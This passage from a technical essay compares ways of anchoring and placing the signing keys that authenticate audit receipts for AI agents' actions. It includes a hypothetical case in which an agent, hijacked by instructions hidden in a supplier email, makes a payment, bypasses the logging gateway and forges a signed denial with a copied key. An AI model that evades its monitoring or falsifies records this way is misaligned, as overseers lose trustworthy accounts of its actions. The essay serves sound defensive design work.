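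Farley says acta receipts provide tamper detection "without PKI infrastructure". PKI (public-key infrastructure) is the system of CAs, certificates and rules that connects keys to names. Yet Farley's later ranking of acceptable key sources starts with a key set at a web address authenticated through either the Web PKI (the CAs that browsers trust) or signed DNS records. Decentralized identifiers come second, and keys the verifier has configured by hand come third. The last is a key list at a fixed place on the issuer's domain, which is acceptable only if something independent authenticates the domain.

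The two statements are compatible only if read narrowly. A program that already has the right key can detect a change to a receipt without certificates, but an auditor needs the Web PKI to get that key from a website. Sahu puts key binding outside the scope of the format but sets a stricter requirement for verifiers. Every receipt in that format includes a public key, which the verifier must compare with an anchor obtained through a channel independent of the log.

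#### A pinned key

Pinning means storing a specific key for a given purpose and accepting no other. The auditor might ask for the gateway's key when she signs the audit contract in the summer of 2026 and save it in her program's configuration. Her assurance that the key is authentic is only as reliable as the handover. If the finance director gave it to her in person, she knows which key the manufacturer claimed as its own months before the disputed invoice.

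Whoever gives a verifier the key can deceive her, and so can anyone who can edit her configuration. Ellison and Schneier (2000) point out in *Ten Risks of PKI* that a verifier has no secrets to protect, but an attacker who adds his own key to her list of root keys can issue certificates that pass her checks. Pinning is also laborious when there are many issuers. Figuera (2026) notes in *Notarized Agents* that users of Signet, a tool that signs agents' requests and servers' responses, currently keep their trusted keys in a JSON file they edit by hand. This works for one gateway, but with thousands of services somebody has to maintain a registry, and the verifier then depends on whoever maintains it. Figuera's own design also uses such a registry, where the agent's owner looks up services' keys.

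#### A key set on the issuer's domain

The key list that Farley recommends is a file at `/.well-known/acta-keys.json` on the issuer's domain. The auditor's program downloads it over TLS, the protocol behind `https` addresses. Before a CA issues a certificate for a website, it checks that the applicant controls the domain, for example by asking for a particular file on the server or DNS record. A successful download therefore shows that the file came from a server that someone in control of `maker.example` set up.

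This stops the employee if he has no access to the web server. The server's administrators, the hosting company, and anyone who can take over the domain at its registrar can still defeat it. So can any CA in the auditor's store, because a browser normally accepts a certificate for any domain from any of them. Many roots of equal authority can therefore be riskier than one. To use invented numbers, if 50 such CAs each had an independent 0.1% chance per year of issuing a false certificate to an attacker, the chance of at least one doing so in a year would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

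The auditor must also know which domain to get the key from. The identifiers Farley recommends, such as `sb:issuer:7Hq2VnRt9Kcd`, do not contain a domain. If the employee's cover note directs her to `maker-receipts.example`, a domain he registered, she will download his key over a valid TLS connection.

Even if a verifier downloads the file from the right domain, she can't conclude that the key is independent of the manufacturer. The manufacturer publishes the file, can replace it, and in the simplest installation also holds the private key. TLS gives her good evidence that she has the manufacturer's key, which helps if she distrusts the employee but not if she distrusts the manufacturer.

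The manufacturer could tell the auditor that an outside firm runs the gateway and refer her to the key set on that firm's website. The separate domain would not prove that the firm is independent. Registering a domain costs a few dollars, and some CAs issue free certificates within minutes, so the manufacturer might have invented the firm that morning. Farley deals with a similar problem in an optional field where a receipt can include signed statements by other parties. Before counting such a statement as independent, the verifier must establish from its own trust policy that the other key is not only different but also belongs to a separate control domain, meaning that the receipt's signer cannot use it. Likewise, the auditor would need evidence from outside the TLS check, such as the firm's entry in a company register and a conversation with its staff.

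An operator can also give different keys to different verifiers, because a web server can vary its response based on the requesting computer's address. The manufacturer could create keys A and B, sign the denial with A for the auditor, and sign an approval of the same payment with B for its bank. The auditor's program would receive a file containing only A, and the bank's would receive a file containing only B. Both downloads would be authentic and both receipts would verify. Neither party would see the contradiction, because the two statements are signed with different keys and neither party would know that the other key existed. Farley acknowledges the equivalent problem with receipt chains, where an issuer can show each verifier a different, internally consistent history and nothing in the draft detects it. To detect it, verifiers have to compare what they received, either directly or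 through a public log of keys.

#### Why the identifier is not enough

If the auditor and the bank do compare notes, they should compare complete keys. Base58 has an alphabet of 58 characters, so the 12 characters of the key in the recommended acta identifier carry at most:

12 × log₂ 58 ≈ 12 × 5.858 ≈ 70.3 bits

The real figure is about 68.5 bits, because the first character of a 32-byte key written in Base58 is nearly always one of about 17 characters. That leaves roughly 4.3 × 10²⁰ possible identifiers. An outsider trying a million keys per second would need around 14 million years to match the gateway's identifier.

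The manufacturer has a much easier task because it can choose both keys. It only needs to find any two keys with the same identifier, and random keys begin to collide after approximately the square root of the number of possible identifiers. The expected number of attempts is √(π/2 × 4.3 × 10²⁰), or about 26 billion, which takes a little over seven hours at the same speed. The auditor and the bank could then read their identifiers to each other, find that they match, and still have different keys.

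A longer identifier would prevent this but would still not be a trust anchor. The auditor could use it to find the exact key, but not to determine whose key it is. To know that, she must have learned from the manufacturer, or from someone else who knows, that the identifier belongs to the invoice gateway.

#### DNS records

Farley permits issuers to publish keys in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of domain names, which can also store short texts. Ordinary DNS answers are unsigned, so anyone who can tamper with the auditor's network connection, or with the server that looks up names for her, can substitute another key.

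DNSSEC, an extension of DNS, adds signatures to DNS records, and its trust anchor is the root zone's key. The managers of the root zone, the top of the directory, sign a record identifying the key of a top-level domain such as `.com`. The registry that runs `.com` does the same for each domain below it that uses DNSSEC, and the domain's owner signs the record containing the gateway's key.

Each party in the DNSSEC chain can vouch only for names below its own, so the registry for `.nl` cannot certify a key for a `.com` domain. Fewer parties can therefore deceive the auditor than in the Web PKI, but the registry, the registrar and the company hosting the DNS records still can. Like TLS, DNSSEC authenticates control of a domain, so it does not stop the manufacturer from signing two different answers and sending one to the auditor and the other to the bank.

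#### Decentralized identifiers

A decentralized identifier, or DID, is a text string that a program can resolve to a document containing public keys. The World Wide Web Consortium standardised the general format, and many methods specify how to resolve particular kinds of DID. The method determines how much a DID proves.

With `did:web`, the program downloads the document from a web server over TLS, so the points above about key sets apply. With `did:key`, the identifier is the encoded public key, and anyone can generate one offline. Other methods record changes to an identifier on a blockchain. These records can show that whoever created the identifier, or someone they handed it to, authorised each later key, but they don't show which company that is. To add a key of their own, an attacker would have to steal a controlling key or rewrite the blockchain.

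Farley's list has a gap for `did:key`. The list allows a DID document "whose authenticity follows from the DID method's own verification procedure". Every well-formed `did:key` identifier meets this condition, including one that the employee created a minute ago and wrote into the receipt. Farley's separate ban on embedded keys should exclude that identifier, but a developer who implements only the list could still accept it.

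#### EU trusted lists

Some verifiers need a company's legal identity rather than its domain. Under eIDAS, the European Union's regulation on electronic identification and trust services, each member state publishes a signed list of the providers it has approved to issue qualified certificates, the kind with the strongest legal standing. The European Commission publishes a signed list of these national lists, and the EU's Official Journal contains the certificates for checking the Commission's signature. A verifier can use these certificates as anchors and work down from the Commission's list to a national list, then to a provider, and then to the manufacturer's certificate.

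The manufacturer would obtain a qualified certificate for electronic seals, which are signatures by an organisation, after the certificate provider verifies its identity. If the gateway creates its signatures in the approved way, EU law presumes that the sealed data are intact and come from the organisation named in the certificate, but the manufacturer can still seal a false denial.

A dishonest or compromised provider could certify the wrong key, and so could a national authority that added a fraudulent provider to its list. The lists also record when a provider's status changed, which helps an auditor checking an old receipt. The acta format has no dedicated field for a certificate, but the JSON Web Key format that Farley uses for published keys has an optional `x5c` member that can hold a certification path. The manufacturer could therefore publish its qualified certificate on its website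 without anyone having to trust the site.

#### Sigstore certificates

Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, avoids long-lived signing keys. To sign a file, a developer or an automated job logs in with an account at an identity provider such as Google or GitHub and generates a new key pair. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a ten-minute certificate that names the account and provider. The signer signs the file with the private key and can then discard the key. A gateway could sign receipts the same way, using an account its cloud platform assigns it.

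The verifier needs Fulcio's root certificate, which Sigstore distributes through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering files securely even if the download server is compromised. TUF clients start with a root file that lists trusted keys and how many of them must sign an update. Sigstore has five root keyholders, and three of them have to sign any change to this file. The first root file can't be checked against an earlier one. It usually comes with the verification program, so whoever supplied the program could have supplied a false root.

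A valid Sigstore certificate shows that the signer could log in to the named account at the time. The account's owner, the identity provider, Fulcio's operators or three cooperating root keyholders could produce a misleading certificate. If the account belongs to the manufacturer, Sigstore offers no more independence from the manufacturer than the manufacturer's own website does.

The verifier must also specify in advance which account and provider to accept. If the auditor's program checked only that a receipt had a valid Sigstore certificate, the employee could sign a forgery with his private email account and it would pass. Because the certificate is valid for only ten minutes, the auditor also needs independent evidence that the gateway signed within that time.

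### When a trusted root fails

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority whose root the major browsers accepted. An intruder broke into its network in June 2011 and, over the following weeks, issued at least 531 false certificates, including one that covered every address ending in `google.com`. Someone then used this certificate to intercept Google traffic, mostly from Iran. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted about 300,000 IP addresses that had received it.

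The false Google certificate would have passed the procedure in the three-certificate example, because its signatures led to an accepted root, its dates were current and its name matched the site. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google one and did not warn the public. The intruder had left DigiNotar without a reliable record of what its systems had signed, and a CA cannot put a certificate on a revocation list if it does not know the certificate exists. DigiNotar's certificate status service eventually had to treat as revoked every serial number it did not recognise.

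A user in Iran exposed the interception in late August by reporting a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Google had built pins for its own sites into Chrome, so the browser rejected the certificate DigiNotar had issued even though its path was valid. Browser makers then removed DigiNotar's root, which also cut off its legitimate customers, including Dutch government services. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September. The failure happened even though DigiNotar had official approval and was on the Dutch regulator's register of providers of qualified certificates, a forerunner of today's trusted lists.

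Browsers accepted DigiNotar's root for every domain, although the company's business was mainly Dutch. A constraint limiting the root to names ending in `.nl` could have reduced the damage. The Google certificate would have failed the name check, though an attacker could still have impersonated Dutch sites.

Ellison and Schneier ask of certificate authorities (CAs), "Who do we trust, and for what?" They observe that cryptographers call a CA "trusted" when it handles its own private keys well, but such a CA may not be an authority on what it certifies. In their example, a website's certificate contained a company name and a domain name, but other bodies were responsible for registering both. They also doubt that a name is enough to identify someone, because a stranger who receives a certificate for "John Robinson" can't tell which John Robinson the CA meant.

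CAs now test control of a domain directly, so the complaint about domain names is somewhat weaker, but it applies fully to decision receipts. Larkfield may know that a company owns `maker.example`, but it cannot know whether a certain key belongs to the program that enforces the company's payment rules or to a laptop in the accounts department. Only the manufacturer, the company under audit, can say which, so its own CA signs the gateway's certificate in the example.

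Ellison and Schneier's critics did not dispute that vendors had oversold PKI. *Response To "Ten Risks Of PKI"* accepts that the article raises valid points but complains that it left the reader without a resolution. Laurie, in *Seven and a Half Non-risks of PKI*, argues that, oversold or not, PKI was the only thing available that began to solve some of the problem.

Laurie's argument still holds for many verifiers because even a flawed shared root provides evidence that an embedded key does not. Suppose the employee has a 1 in 200 chance of getting a false certificate for the gateway from Larkfield or the manufacturer's CA. A valid path then multiplies the auditor's odds against his forgery by 200. Even if he could subvert the root one time in ten, a valid path would multiply them by 10. A valid signature under an embedded key has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged.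 An auditor with 300 clients, many of them strangers, may have no practical way to pin every key by hand, so she is far better off with a flawed shared root than with none.

How much protection a path check gives depends on the attacker. Whoever held the false Google certificate issued by DigiNotar had a probability close to 1 of passing the check, so it gave almost no protection against them. The failure of a shared root also affects everyone who relies on it, whereas a mistake in one auditor's pinned keys affects only her. An auditor who can get the key directly from the manufacturer should pin it.

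The verifier can also require both checks, as Chrome did for Google's sites. If the employee has a 1 in 200 chance of obtaining a false certificate and, independently, a 1 in 50 chance of deceiving her when she confirms the fingerprint by phone, his chance of passing both checks is 1 in 10,000.

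## Who should hold the signing key

An anchored key protects the auditor against outsiders, but it doesn't improve the odds of a truthful gateway versus a lying key holder, which were 18 to 1 in the earlier example. To improve those odds, she needs evidence from someone with less reason or less opportunity to lie.

The manufacturer could have a reason. If its gateway let the $240,000 through, a denial on file would hide a failure of its controls. The payment service gains nothing from that lie, though it could have its own reasons to lie, for instance if it had paid the invoice twice. Opportunity depends on who can use the key and on how much of the event the signer observes. The usual places for the key compare as follows:

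| Where the key is | What the signer observes | Who can forge | Who can omit | Whom it can satisfy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own process | Everything the agent's software does | The operator, or anyone who takes over the agent | The same people | Developers looking for bugs |
| Gateway run by the operator | Requests that pass through the gateway | The operator, or anyone who breaks into the gateway | The operator, or an agent that gets round the gateway | The operator's security staff and internal auditors |
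| Called service | Calls that reach the service | The service | The service, or an agent that never calls it | People who distrust the operator but not the service |
| Operator, with an outside custodian storing the records | Custodian: only what the operator submits | The operator at the time of submission, and later only with the custodian's help | The operator before submission, the custodian afterwards | Outsiders worried that the operator will rewrite its records |

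### The agent's own process

The easiest place for the key is inside the program that runs the agent. That program handles every prompt, tool call and reply, so its records can be very detailed. But anyone who takes over the program also controls its records.

Suppose the agent follows hidden instructions in a supplier's email, pays the $240,000, and then signs a receipt with the decision `deny`. The signature is genuine, so the auditor's program accepts it under the anchored key. In *Mediator Receipts*, Waldrep imagines an auditor asking a vendor to rule out this kind of fraud. If the vendor's agent holds the key, the vendor can only answer that it trusts the agent's software.

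According to MCP Tool Shop's *Receipts & signing*, an Ed25519 key, unlike a shared secret, lets third parties verify a receipt. But an attacker who can run code as the operator and read the key file can forge receipts with either.

Signing inside the process can still catch a language model that makes things up. The model only writes text, and the surrounding program makes the tool calls. If the model reports that it compared the invoice with a purchase order, but the program has no signed record of looking one up, the developer knows the report is false. Figuera describes such a design by Basu and notes that it does not protect against a compromised operator.

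Waldrep considers in-process signing sufficient for internal use, except where the agent itself may be under scrutiny. That exception covers most security investigations, because investigators usually want to know whether someone hijacked the agent.

### A gateway run by the operator

Waldrep develops Pipelock, a gateway that sits between an agent and the network. It scans outgoing requests for leaked secrets and incoming replies for planted instructions, allows or blocks them, and signs receipts for its decisions. The agent has no access to the signing key. If the supplier's email takes over the agent, the agent can still request the payment, but it can't sign the receipt for the gateway's decision.

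#### When both run under one user account

This separation depends on how the operator installs the gateway. Linux normally grants permission to read a file to a user account, and every program running under that account gets it. If the agent and the gateway share an account, the agent can read the gateway's private key. A hijacked agent with access to a command line could then do the following:

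1. It copies the key file.
2. It sends the payment request directly to the payment service, without going through the gateway.
3. It builds a denial with the correct fields and signs it with the copied key.

Waldrep acknowledges that if Pipelock shares an account with the agent, it is in the same position as an agent that signs its own receipts. Pipelock doesn't enforce separate accounts, so the operator must keep them separate.

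Other gateways probably have the same weakness. Figuera describes the reference implementation of Farley's acta format as a proxy that exchanges messages with the agent through standard input and output. The agent's software normally starts such a proxy itself, so the proxy runs under the same user account as the agent. Unless somebody changes this, the agent can read the proxy's key.

Pipelock offers a stricter installation for Linux, with separate accounts for the operator, the gateway and the agent. The agent runs in an isolated network whose only exit is the gateway, and firewall rules provide a second barrier. This setup protects the key and makes it much harder for the agent to bypass the gateway.

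An auditor can't tell from a receipt which installation the manufacturer used, because the signature is valid either way. She has to inspect the machine or rely on someone who has.

#### What a gateway can miss

A gateway may handle a request without being able to read it. Programs often reach websites through an encrypted tunnel, and Pipelock checks only the host name and URL unless the operator lets it decrypt the tunnel. Without decryption, Pipelock could record that the agent contacted the payment service, but not that the agent asked for $240,000.

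Pipelock routinely issues receipts for blocked requests, but it enforces them for allowed requests only if the operator turns on `require_receipts`. An operator who leaves it off could have a full record of refusals but gaps among the approvals, which usually matter more to an auditor. Pipelock reports that, with the setting on, version 3.7.0 handled a million requests without a missing receipt, at 333 requests per second on a six-core processor. This is good evidence that the software doesn't lose receipts under load, but the test doesn't cover an operator who drops them on purpose.

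The operator also holds the key. Pipelock's documentation acknowledges that a receipt therefore doesn't prove the operator is honest, but says it does prove what the gateway decided. It proves this only if the operator never used the key outside the gateway.

Open-source verification programs let anyone check that a receipt is intact and which key signed it. They can't show whether the receipt is honest, so Waldrep claims too much in writing that anyone can check this because the programs are open source. Even to check integrity and the signing key, the person verifying should supply the key, because Pipelock's Python verifier otherwise accepts the key in the first receipt of a chain as the right one for the rest.

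#### The Action Attestation Layer

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes a wrapper around each of the agent's tools, called the Action Attestation Layer. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper hashes the arguments, forwards the call and hashes the result. It then sends the record to a separate signing program, the Verifier Stack. A receipt has the form

R = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t, σ⟩

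where t is the time and σ is the Verifier Stack's signature. It covers both the request and the result, whereas an access-decision receipt in the acta format records only the decision.

Gupta claims that these receipts provide non-repudiation, meaning that the agent can't deny having performed an action. But the agent doesn't sign the receipts; the Verifier Stack issues them. In Gupta's tests, the Verifier Stack ran as a local service, and someone who controls that service could attribute any action to the agent.

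Gupta also claims that an agent can't act undetected, because every valid tool call goes through the wrapper. But a hijacked agent that opens its own network connection isn't making a valid tool call, and the Verifier Stack can only refuse to sign requests it receives. To block that connection, the operator needs network isolation like Pipelock's, which Gupta doesn't include in the design.

Gupta's results don't settle the question. Signed receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of 150 test episodes, which is hard to reconcile with a guarantee that no action goes unrecorded. The measure is also unclear, because a version without the verifier, which presumably had no signed receipts, scored 62%.

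#### The case for signing at the gateway

For the refused invoice, the gateway's receipt may be the only one available. The gateway stopped the request, so the payment service never received it and has nothing to sign. The gateway also has the policy that led to the refusal, which the payment service would not have. A draft on the IETF's website specifies records called Agent Action Capsules and requires one for every decision, including refusals, on the grounds that a refusal shows an auditor that the control worked.

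The manufacturer can install a gateway without anyone's permission. The gateway covers calls to hundreds of services, most of which may never issue receipts, and to internal tools that have no outside party to sign for them.

It is also enough for most internal audits. The manufacturer's internal auditor mainly suspects the agent, an intruder, or someone like the employee in accounts, and none of them can use the key if the installation is sound. She works for the company, so she doesn't need protection against it as a whole, but she does need protection against the gateway's administrators. The company should therefore give control of the key to a department that neither runs the agent nor approves payments.

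Some designers now limit their claims accordingly. Chueayen (2026), in *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions*, promises evidence only of "what the issuer's signing key attested was decided". Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, says that a receipt does not establish that its inputs were true or that a named person approved the action beforehand. An outside auditor can use such a receipt as the manufacturer's formal account of the event. If that account later turns out to be false, the manufacturer can't easily deny having given it.

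### Two signatures with one owner

Some designs add a second signature. Whether it helps depends on who controls the second key and whether its holder checks anything before signing.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026) presents AgentBound, an enforcement service that checks each action against the permissions delegated to the agent, a "constitution" of behavioural rules signed by its owner, and a contract describing what the action does on the target site. AgentBound applies the strictest of the three results. In one example, the agent has permission to launch an advertising campaign, but the constitution requires review, so the agent must wait for a human to approve.

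The agent signs the receipt first. The enforcement service then signs the receipt, the agent's signature and the final decision together, so nobody can later replace the agent's signature without invalidating the service's. The receipt also identifies the exact versions of the rules, so an auditor can retrieve them and rerun the decision, which would expose a service that had misapplied its own rules. But the rerun uses the request as recorded, so if the manufacturer recorded a request for $40,000 when the agent had asked for $240,000, the rerun would confirm that the service was right to allow the request.

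Let c be the probability that the second signer would sign a false record that the first signer has already signed. If the second signer always signs true records, a second signature multiplies the auditor's odds by 1/c. The table starts from her odds of 18 to 1 and uses invented values of c:

| Second signer | c | Odds that the record is true |
|---|---|---|
| Another program run by the manufacturer | 1 | 18 to 1 |
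| Another company that signs without checking | 1 | 18 to 1 |
| Another company that saw the event and would join in the lie one time in 50 | 0.02 | 900 to 1 |

If the manufacturer controls both keys and is willing to lie, it will sign false receipts with both. The second signature is then as likely to appear on a false receipt as on a true one, so it gives a verifier no evidence about whether the manufacturer is lying. The same is true of a signature checked against an embedded key.

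Two keys under one owner do help against an outsider, because a thief has to steal both. But if the manufacturer keeps both on one machine under one account, a single break-in may be enough. The agent's signature also prevents someone who has broken into only the enforcement service from forging a request from the agent.

Kaul and colleagues say that AgentBound lets people verify governance independently instead of having to trust it. Yet they assume that the enforcement engine and its keys are uncompromised and that no action bypasses the engine. Anyone who doubts the operator would doubt these assumptions too. They have specified a benchmark but have not yet published results.

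Signet's developers offer a request-and-response signing tool whose receipts can be signed by both the agent and the server "when you control both sides", which is the case in the first row of the table. In a comparison of receipt systems, Figuera denies that Signet has receiver-side signing, despite describing its servers as signing with their own keys. That verdict is fair when one company runs both ends, but it would be wrong if a payment service ran a Signet server for its customers' agents.

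In IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026), the agent that performs a task signs the result, and the caller who requested the task may sign the same data. The agent and caller could belong to different companies, in which case c may be well below 1. But the caller's signature is only recommended, so a receipt without one is still valid, and the verifier can't tell whether the caller refused to sign or was never asked.

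### The service that receives the call

The payment service would have moved the money, so it knows whether it received a payment request and what it did in response. If it signs the receipt, the manufacturer can't produce a false one without stealing the service's key or persuading the service to cooperate. Figuera built a protocol called Sello on this principle.

To understand Sello, suppose the manufacturer now pays a hosting company to run its agent. The manufacturer is the agent's owner, the hosting company is the operator, and the owner wants to know what the agent did without having to trust the operator. Figuera assumes that an attacker may control the agent, the operator's machines and the network between them, and may read the log or submit anything to it. The other assumptions are that the attacker does not have the services' signing keys or the owner's decryption key, and that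 at least one of the services the agent calls is honest.

Figuera modeled Sello on Apple's Find My network. An AirTag has no internet connection, so passing iPhones report its position in encrypted messages that only the tag's owner can read. In Sello, the agent takes the place of the tag, and the services it calls take the place of the iPhones.

#### Getting the owner's key to the service

Sello publishes receipts in a public log, so the payment service must first encrypt them with the manufacturer's public key. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the matching private key can decrypt it. If the service got the public key from the agent, a hijacked agent could supply an attacker's key instead.

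Sello puts the owner's encryption key in an extra field, `owner_hpke_pk`, of the authorization token, a signed statement of the agent's permissions that the agent must show to the service anyway. Replacing the key invalidates the token's signature, so the service would reject the request. Figuera searched the authorization token standards and found no earlier use of this technique.

This protects the owner only if the operator can't issue tokens. If the hosting company could, it might give the agent a second token containing its own encryption key. The payment service would then encrypt the receipt for the hosting company instead of the manufacturer, and the manufacturer would search with the token it knew about and find nothing. The token's issuer therefore needs to be the manufacturer or someone it trusts, though Figuera's list of participants doesn't include an issuer.

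#### From the call to the owner's records

When the agent asks for a payment, the payment service does the following:

1. It verifies the token's signature with the issuer's public key.
2. It makes the payment or refuses it.
3. It writes the body of the receipt, which contains an identifier for the agent, the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the result (`success`, `error` or `denied`) and the time.
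4. It encrypts the body with the owner's key from the token.
5. It adds a readable header and signs the header and the encrypted body with its own Ed25519 key. The header identifies the service's key and the log, and includes a hash of the token.
6. It sends the receipt to the log, which returns a proof that it has included it.

Leaving out the header, Figuera writes the result as

receipt = COSE_Sign1(HPKE.Seal_pk_owner(body), sk_service)

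HPKE is a standard public-key encryption method, and COSE_Sign1 is a compact binary format for data with one signature. The agent holds none of the private keys. The service sends the receipt directly to the log, so the hosting company has no chance to edit it.

To find out what the agent did, the manufacturer does the following:

1. It hashes the token and asks the log for every receipt with that hash.
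2. It checks that each receipt names the log that returned it, and verifies the log's proof.
3. It looks up the service's public key in a registry and verifies the signature.
4. It decrypts the body with its private key. The header is an input to this step, so decryption fails if someone has moved the body to another header.

#### Speed

Figuera measured these operations on an Apple M2 laptop, with a mock log running inside the test program. In runs of 1,000 receipts, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to verify one. The 99th percentiles were about 1.5 and 1.0 milliseconds. A receipt is 467 bytes whatever the size of the request, because it contains only hashes of the request and response. Verifying 100,000 receipts would take about 32 seconds of processor time.

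The cryptography is therefore fast enough for almost any service. The figures exclude the time needed to send a receipt to a real log, which Figuera did not measure. A service can answer the agent first and submit the receipt in the background, but if the service crashes before submitting, it could lose the receipt unless it has stored a copy.

#### What Sello leaves open

An agent that calls no service leaves no receipt, so an owner who finds nothing in the log can't tell whether the agent was idle or acting elsewhere. The log may also be withholding receipts. The result `denied` covers only refusals by the service itself, so Sello would have no record of the invoice that the manufacturer's gateway refused.

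A service can sign a false receipt, alone or together with the operator. Figuera proposes comparing receipts from several services. A genuine purchase might leave receipts from a supplier, a carrier and a bank, while an invented one would lack some of these. This helps when an action involves several companies, but a single payment may involve only one service.

The owner also depends on the registry of services' keys, a JSON file signed by a "trust root operator". Figuera calls the file a stopgap and expects a later version to use something like Sigstore's short-lived certificates. The registry lists revoked keys, and Sello applies a rule to them based on the log's clock.

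Adoption is the most serious limit. Figuera put it at zero in 2026, and answered the question of why a service would issue receipts with "they wouldn't". That could change if regulators required receipts, payment systems refused to settle transactions without them, or customers paid more for services that issue them, but none of this had happened. Issuing receipts takes little programming. With version 0.1.13 of the Sello Python package (June 2026), a developer adds one line above a function to make it issue them. But someone still has to run the software, protect the key and answer for what it signs, while the customer gets the benefit.

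#### What the auditor can get from it

Sello serves the agent's owner, not the auditor. With the token, she can learn from the log that the payment service signed something about that agent, but she can't read it unless the manufacturer decrypts the receipts for her or gives her its private key. Even then, as with the acta receipt, she needs the original request to learn the amount.

Figuera sketches an extension, which nobody has built, that encrypts each receipt to a second key, such as a regulator's. The second key could also belong to an auditor, who would then no longer need the manufacturer's help to decrypt receipts.

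For a single disputed invoice, she would do better to ask the payment service for a statement. Auditors already ask their clients' banks to confirm balances directly, for the same reason that Sello has the service sign. Signed receipts would become useful when there are thousands of payments across dozens of services, too many to confirm by letter.

### An outside custodian

An operator can keep its signing key and have someone else store the signed records. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) calls the party that stores them the Evidence Custodian. SCITT is an IETF framework in which an issuer registers signed statements with a service that keeps a permanent record of them.

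In Emirdag's design, the operator signs a record of each action and submits it to the custodian. The custodian checks the signature, the format, the record's number and its link to the previous record. It then stores the record and returns an Evidence Receipt, which contains the record's hash, position and time of admission and is signed with the custodian's own key.

Two separate companies have now signed, but the custodian did not see the agent ask for the payment. It will accept any correctly formatted denial, true or false, so c is 1 for whether the record was true when the manufacturer submitted it (see the second row of the table).

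Without a custodian, the manufacturer could wait until the auditor asks about the $240,000 and then rewrite its chain. If an honest custodian held the key, the manufacturer would have had to lie in September, before it knew which payments anyone would question. This is a considerable improvement, because most companies that rewrite records probably do so after a problem comes to light.

The custodian can do less about records it never receives. Gaps in the numbering reveal a suppressed record only if it already had a number, although Emirdag claims they reveal suppression even if an attacker controls the software that captures the agent's actions. If that software ignores an action completely, the next one takes the number and no gap appears. The refused invoice would also fit the format poorly, because it permits only the outcomes completed, failed, partially completed, reversed and pending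 confirmation.

An outside company could instead run the gateway and sign its decisions. The company would see requests as they arrived, so its signature would be evidence of what they contained. But the manufacturer would have to send its traffic, possibly including passwords and customer data, through that company's systems. Waldrep lists third-party attestation as a plan for Pipelock but says it is still unclear who the third party should be.

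#### Who pays the custodian

Emirdag requires the custodian to have no financial or operational interest in the agent's behaviour, but doesn't say who pays the custodian. Emirdag's company, VERIDIC, appears to intend to sell custody. *Evidence Envelope Specification v0.1* (Emirdag, 2026) makes the record format free for anyone to use but keeps VERIDIC's record chain, key management and access controls proprietary.

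The operator is the obvious customer for a custodian. A custodian paid by the manufacturer could meet Emirdag's requirement, because it would have no stake in whether the agent paid a particular invoice, but it would still want to keep the manufacturer as a client. The auditor is in the same position, since the manufacturer pays her too. Professional rules and the threat of losing her licence limit what she would do for a client, but the draft provides nothing comparable for custodians.

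The custodian can't fabricate records on its own because it can't sign as the manufacturer. Together, the custodian and the manufacturer could rewrite the whole chain, which Emirdag calls the fundamental limitation of any two-party system. If someone else had kept an Evidence Receipt from before the change, it would expose them because its hash would no longer match the chain.

The cheapest protection is to send copies of the Evidence Receipts elsewhere as the custodian issues them. The manufacturer could agree in the audit contract to send them to the auditor every day. The auditor wouldn't need to read them until a dispute arose, and because she had copies, it would matter much less who had paid the custodian. An insurer that covers losses caused by the agent could also choose and pay the custodian, because the insurer would bear the cost of a false record.

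Under either arrangement, she can't tell whether the denial was true when the manufacturer signed it. Toraman keeps the gateway's record of its decision separate from an outside witness's record of what another system observed. For the $240,000 invoice, she could ask for the denial, with an Evidence Receipt from September, and the payment service's own list of payments to that supplier. If the payment appears on the list, either the denial is false or someone paid the invoice another way. If it doesn't, the manufacturer could have hidden a payment through that service only with the help of the service, which had nothing to gain.

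## Hardware attestation as a trust root

Somebody could change the gateway's installation the day after an auditor inspects it. Remote attestation relies instead on the processor, which hashes the software it starts and signs the result with a key that the operator should be unable to read. The chip maker certifies that key, so the chip maker's root can serve as a trust anchor for a machine that the operator owns and runs.

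The strongest versions of hardware attestation use a trusted execution environment (TEE), in which the processor encrypts a program's memory and shuts out the operating system and its administrators. Intel's SGX protects individual programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines (VMs). The VM approach suits a gateway better because its developer can move it into a VM with few changes.

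### Roles and measurements

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, also known as RFC 9334, define the usual vocabulary:

| Role | Task | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server that runs the gateway |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | The chip maker |
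| Reference value provider | Supplies the values that good evidence should contain | The gateway's developer |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The auditor's program, or an attestation service |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The auditor |

A verifier in this sense checks hardware evidence and need not look at receipts. The auditor can use an attestation service in two ways. In the "passport model", the gateway sends its evidence to the service and gets back a signed result, which it can show to anyone. In the "background-check model", the auditor receives the evidence and forwards it to the service. Both save her from dealing with every chip maker's formats and keys, but she needs the service's key as an anchor. If the manufacturer runs the service, the manufacturer is again vouching for itself.

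The evidence starts with measurements, which are hashes of software taken before it runs. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the operating system kernel before starting it. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the verifier has to rely on the endorser's claims about it.

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many PCs and servers, stores such measurements in registers. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register r. It can only extend r with the hash h of the next component:

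r_new = SHA-256(r_old ‖ h)

where ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so malware that starts late can't restore the value of a clean boot. However, a TPM doesn't measure anything itself and depends on other software to supply the hashes. With SEV-SNP and TDX, the processor and its firmware measure the VM's initial contents.

### How the receipt key gets its link to the chip

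Suppose the manufacturer runs its gateway in a SEV-SNP machine, and the auditor wants to obtain the receipt key in the summer of 2026, before any dispute:

1. The chip measures the VM's initial contents and starts it.
2. The gateway generates an Ed25519 key pair inside the VM and keeps the private key there.
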